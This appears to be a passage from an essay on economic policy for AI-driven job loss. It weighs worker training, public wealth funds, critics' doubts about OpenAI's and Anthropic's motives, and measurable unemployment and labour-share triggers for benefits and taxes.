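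Training in AI and access to it can raise people's earnings only while the work of AI-assisted people stays valuable. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40,000, and a $5,000 course in using AI raises her pay to $48,000. The course pays for itself in less than a year. If a new AI system then keeps accounts better without her for $3,000 a year, the course no longer earns her anything. Free access to the system wouldn't restore her income, because her clients would have it too and wouldn't need her to operate it. She would still benefit as a consumer, for example by asking it about her health or using it to plan a holiday. A policy roadmap in the newsletter Hyperdimensional leaves open whether human labour will become obsolete, and sets out how politicians might "bet on human agency".

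Shares in AI companies, by contrast, act like insurance against being surpassed. If AI makes the bookkeeper more valuable, her wage rises and she hardly needs a dividend. If AI replaces her, the companies that own it will probably be worth much more, and so will her shares. Trammell and Ho add in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that capital's share of income could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain, so shared ownership could reduce inequality even without mass unemployment.

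A wealth fund would be incomplete insurance, though. Competition could drive down the price of AI until its developers earned little, and the profits would then go to chip makers, landowners or companies that use AI. A fund that owned a broad mix of assets would cover this case better than one that owned only shares in OpenAI. The news site Futurism objects that a wealth fund ties the public's welfare to booms and busts in the technology industry. A crash in AI shares could cause a recession, and people would then lose their dividends and their jobs at the same time. So a fund could protect people if AI succeeds, but they would still need unemployment benefits in case it disappoints investors.

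The accounts also need time to grow. At 7% a year, $5,000 becomes about $9,800 after ten years but only $5,350 after one. Anthropic therefore wants to open the accounts before any disruption is visible, and admits that they can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the existing federal accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to be able to hold stakes in AI companies as well.

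The people who most need the insurance might not get it. OpenAI says solutions must be global, but an American fund would pay American citizens. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an American AI system and own no part of it.

### Whose interests the word serves

Critics of OpenAI's paper mostly accept its ideas and distrust its motives. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, says that OpenAI has more at stake in this debate than anyone, and that its proposals would leave it significant freedom under constraints it largely helped to define. She still thinks the paper deserves attention, because most governments treat AI as a technology problem rather than a change in the structure of the economy.

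The word "superintelligence" adds urgency to economic proposals. OpenAI says that on the way to superintelligence, "incremental policy updates won't be enough". Yet Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, says that the Senate's nine AI policy forums in 2023 and 2024 had already covered all of this. She thinks the hard part is building the mechanisms, not naming the solutions. That is a fair criticism of the proposed wealth fund, which had no source of money or manager. Urgency can push politicians to fill such gaps, but it can also push them to accept the first detailed proposal, which in this case was OpenAI's.

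Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the paper may distract from regulation. Its ideas require huge political effort, so he reads them as public relations "to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". The timing gives his view some support, since Trump had signed an executive order against what he considered burdensome state regulation the previous December. But the paper also proposes audits of the most capable models and a system for reporting incidents, which governments could introduce now. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, calls some of these good ideas.

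Calvin mainly objects to how OpenAI's leaders spend their money. Greg Brockman, the company's president, is the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. The group opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's AI safety law, although OpenAI's paper endorses similar policies. This spending is better evidence than the paper's tone, because it shows which rules people close to the company will pay to stop. Leicht suggests that the industry could prove its sincerity by lobbying for the new agenda.

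Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owns part of a company is less likely to let it fail. The companies could want both this protection and a public share in their profits, since a donated stake would provide both.

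The companies have some answers. OpenAI says the gains might concentrate in a few firms, including itself, and that regulation should not entrench established companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), Altman told Axios that OpenAI's paper is a starting point, not a prescription. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share and that voluntary action is no substitute for rules that bind everyone. It has also committed $350 million to economic policy research and early-career fellowships.

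These answers are more convincing when they cost the companies something. A one-off gift of 5% would cost OpenAI's shareholders less than the tax Altman himself proposed, which would take more than 5% within three years and continue after that. A company could also start some of its proposals, such as a four-day week for its own staff, without waiting for a law.

The easiest way to reduce suspicion would be to drop the word "superintelligence" from policy. Anthropic's framework hardly needs the word, because it describes AI as a possible general substitute for human labour and ties its measures to unemployment. If a law took effect when superintelligence arrived, someone would have to decide whether it had arrived. The developer would hold most of the evidence and would want to tell investors it had succeeded, but it would also want to deny this to the tax authorities.

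### Measurable triggers

A trigger is a number that starts or stops a policy without a new vote. OpenAI already wants this for benefits, and the OpenAI Foundation suggests that tax rates or dividends could adjust in the same way. Each possible trigger has blind spots:

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above a fixed level | Mass job losses | Falling pay, and people who stop looking for work |
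| A fast rise in unemployment | A sudden shock | A slow decline over many years |
| Share of adults with a job | People who stop looking for work | Falling pay |
| Pay in jobs exposed to AI | Wage cuts before job losses | Beginners whom nobody hires |
| Labour share of national income | Gains that go mainly to owners | Which workers are losing |
| AI alone matches people with AI in blind tests | A change in what AI can do | Whether employers use it or can afford it |

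Unemployment is the most familiar of these, but it can fall without anyone finding a job. If ten people in a workforce of 100 are out of work, the unemployment rate is 10%. If six of them give up looking, statisticians no longer count them as part of the workforce, and the rate drops to 4 in 94, or 4.3%. Benefits that end when unemployment falls below 5% would then stop. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch participation in the workforce, underemployment, wages and the labour share as well.

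Another difficulty is that AI could raise unemployment too slowly to trigger aid. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. This works well for recessions, but if AI raised unemployment by 0.03 points every month, the yearly rise would be only 0.36 points. The payments would never start, even though unemployment would be 1.8 points higher after five years. A rule that started payments at a fixed unemployment rate would eventually take effect, so a good law would use both rules.

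In the most severe scenario from Korinek and colleagues, unemployment reaches 11.9% and the labour share falls to 45%. That would probably put the country in Anthropic's middle tier, because 11.9% is below the nearly 15% unemployment reached in April 2020. If wages were fully flexible, most office workers would take large pay cuts instead of losing their jobs, and a law based only on unemployment would not help them.

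Cash support should respond to changes in jobs and pay, since a family needs help whatever caused its loss, while taxes should respond to changes in how income is divided between labour and capital. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. With a labour share of 60%, it collects 26% of national income. If the share falls to 45%, it collects 24.5%, and a formula could restore the difference by raising the tax on capital to about 22.7%. The country might not need the increase, because output in the same severe scenario is 32% higher than without AI, and even the old rates would bring in about 25% more money. The formula would matter more if the cost of supporting people grew faster than that.

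Tests that compare AI with AI-assisted people are a poor trigger for cash payments or taxes, because AI that wins every test may still be too expensive to use. They are better suited to decisions about training. A government that pays for courses in AI-assisted bookkeeping could commission a yearly blind comparison, at equal cost, between trained bookkeepers using AI and the same AI working alone. If the bookkeepers stopped winning, the government could spend the money on courses for other jobs or give it directly to the bookkeepers.
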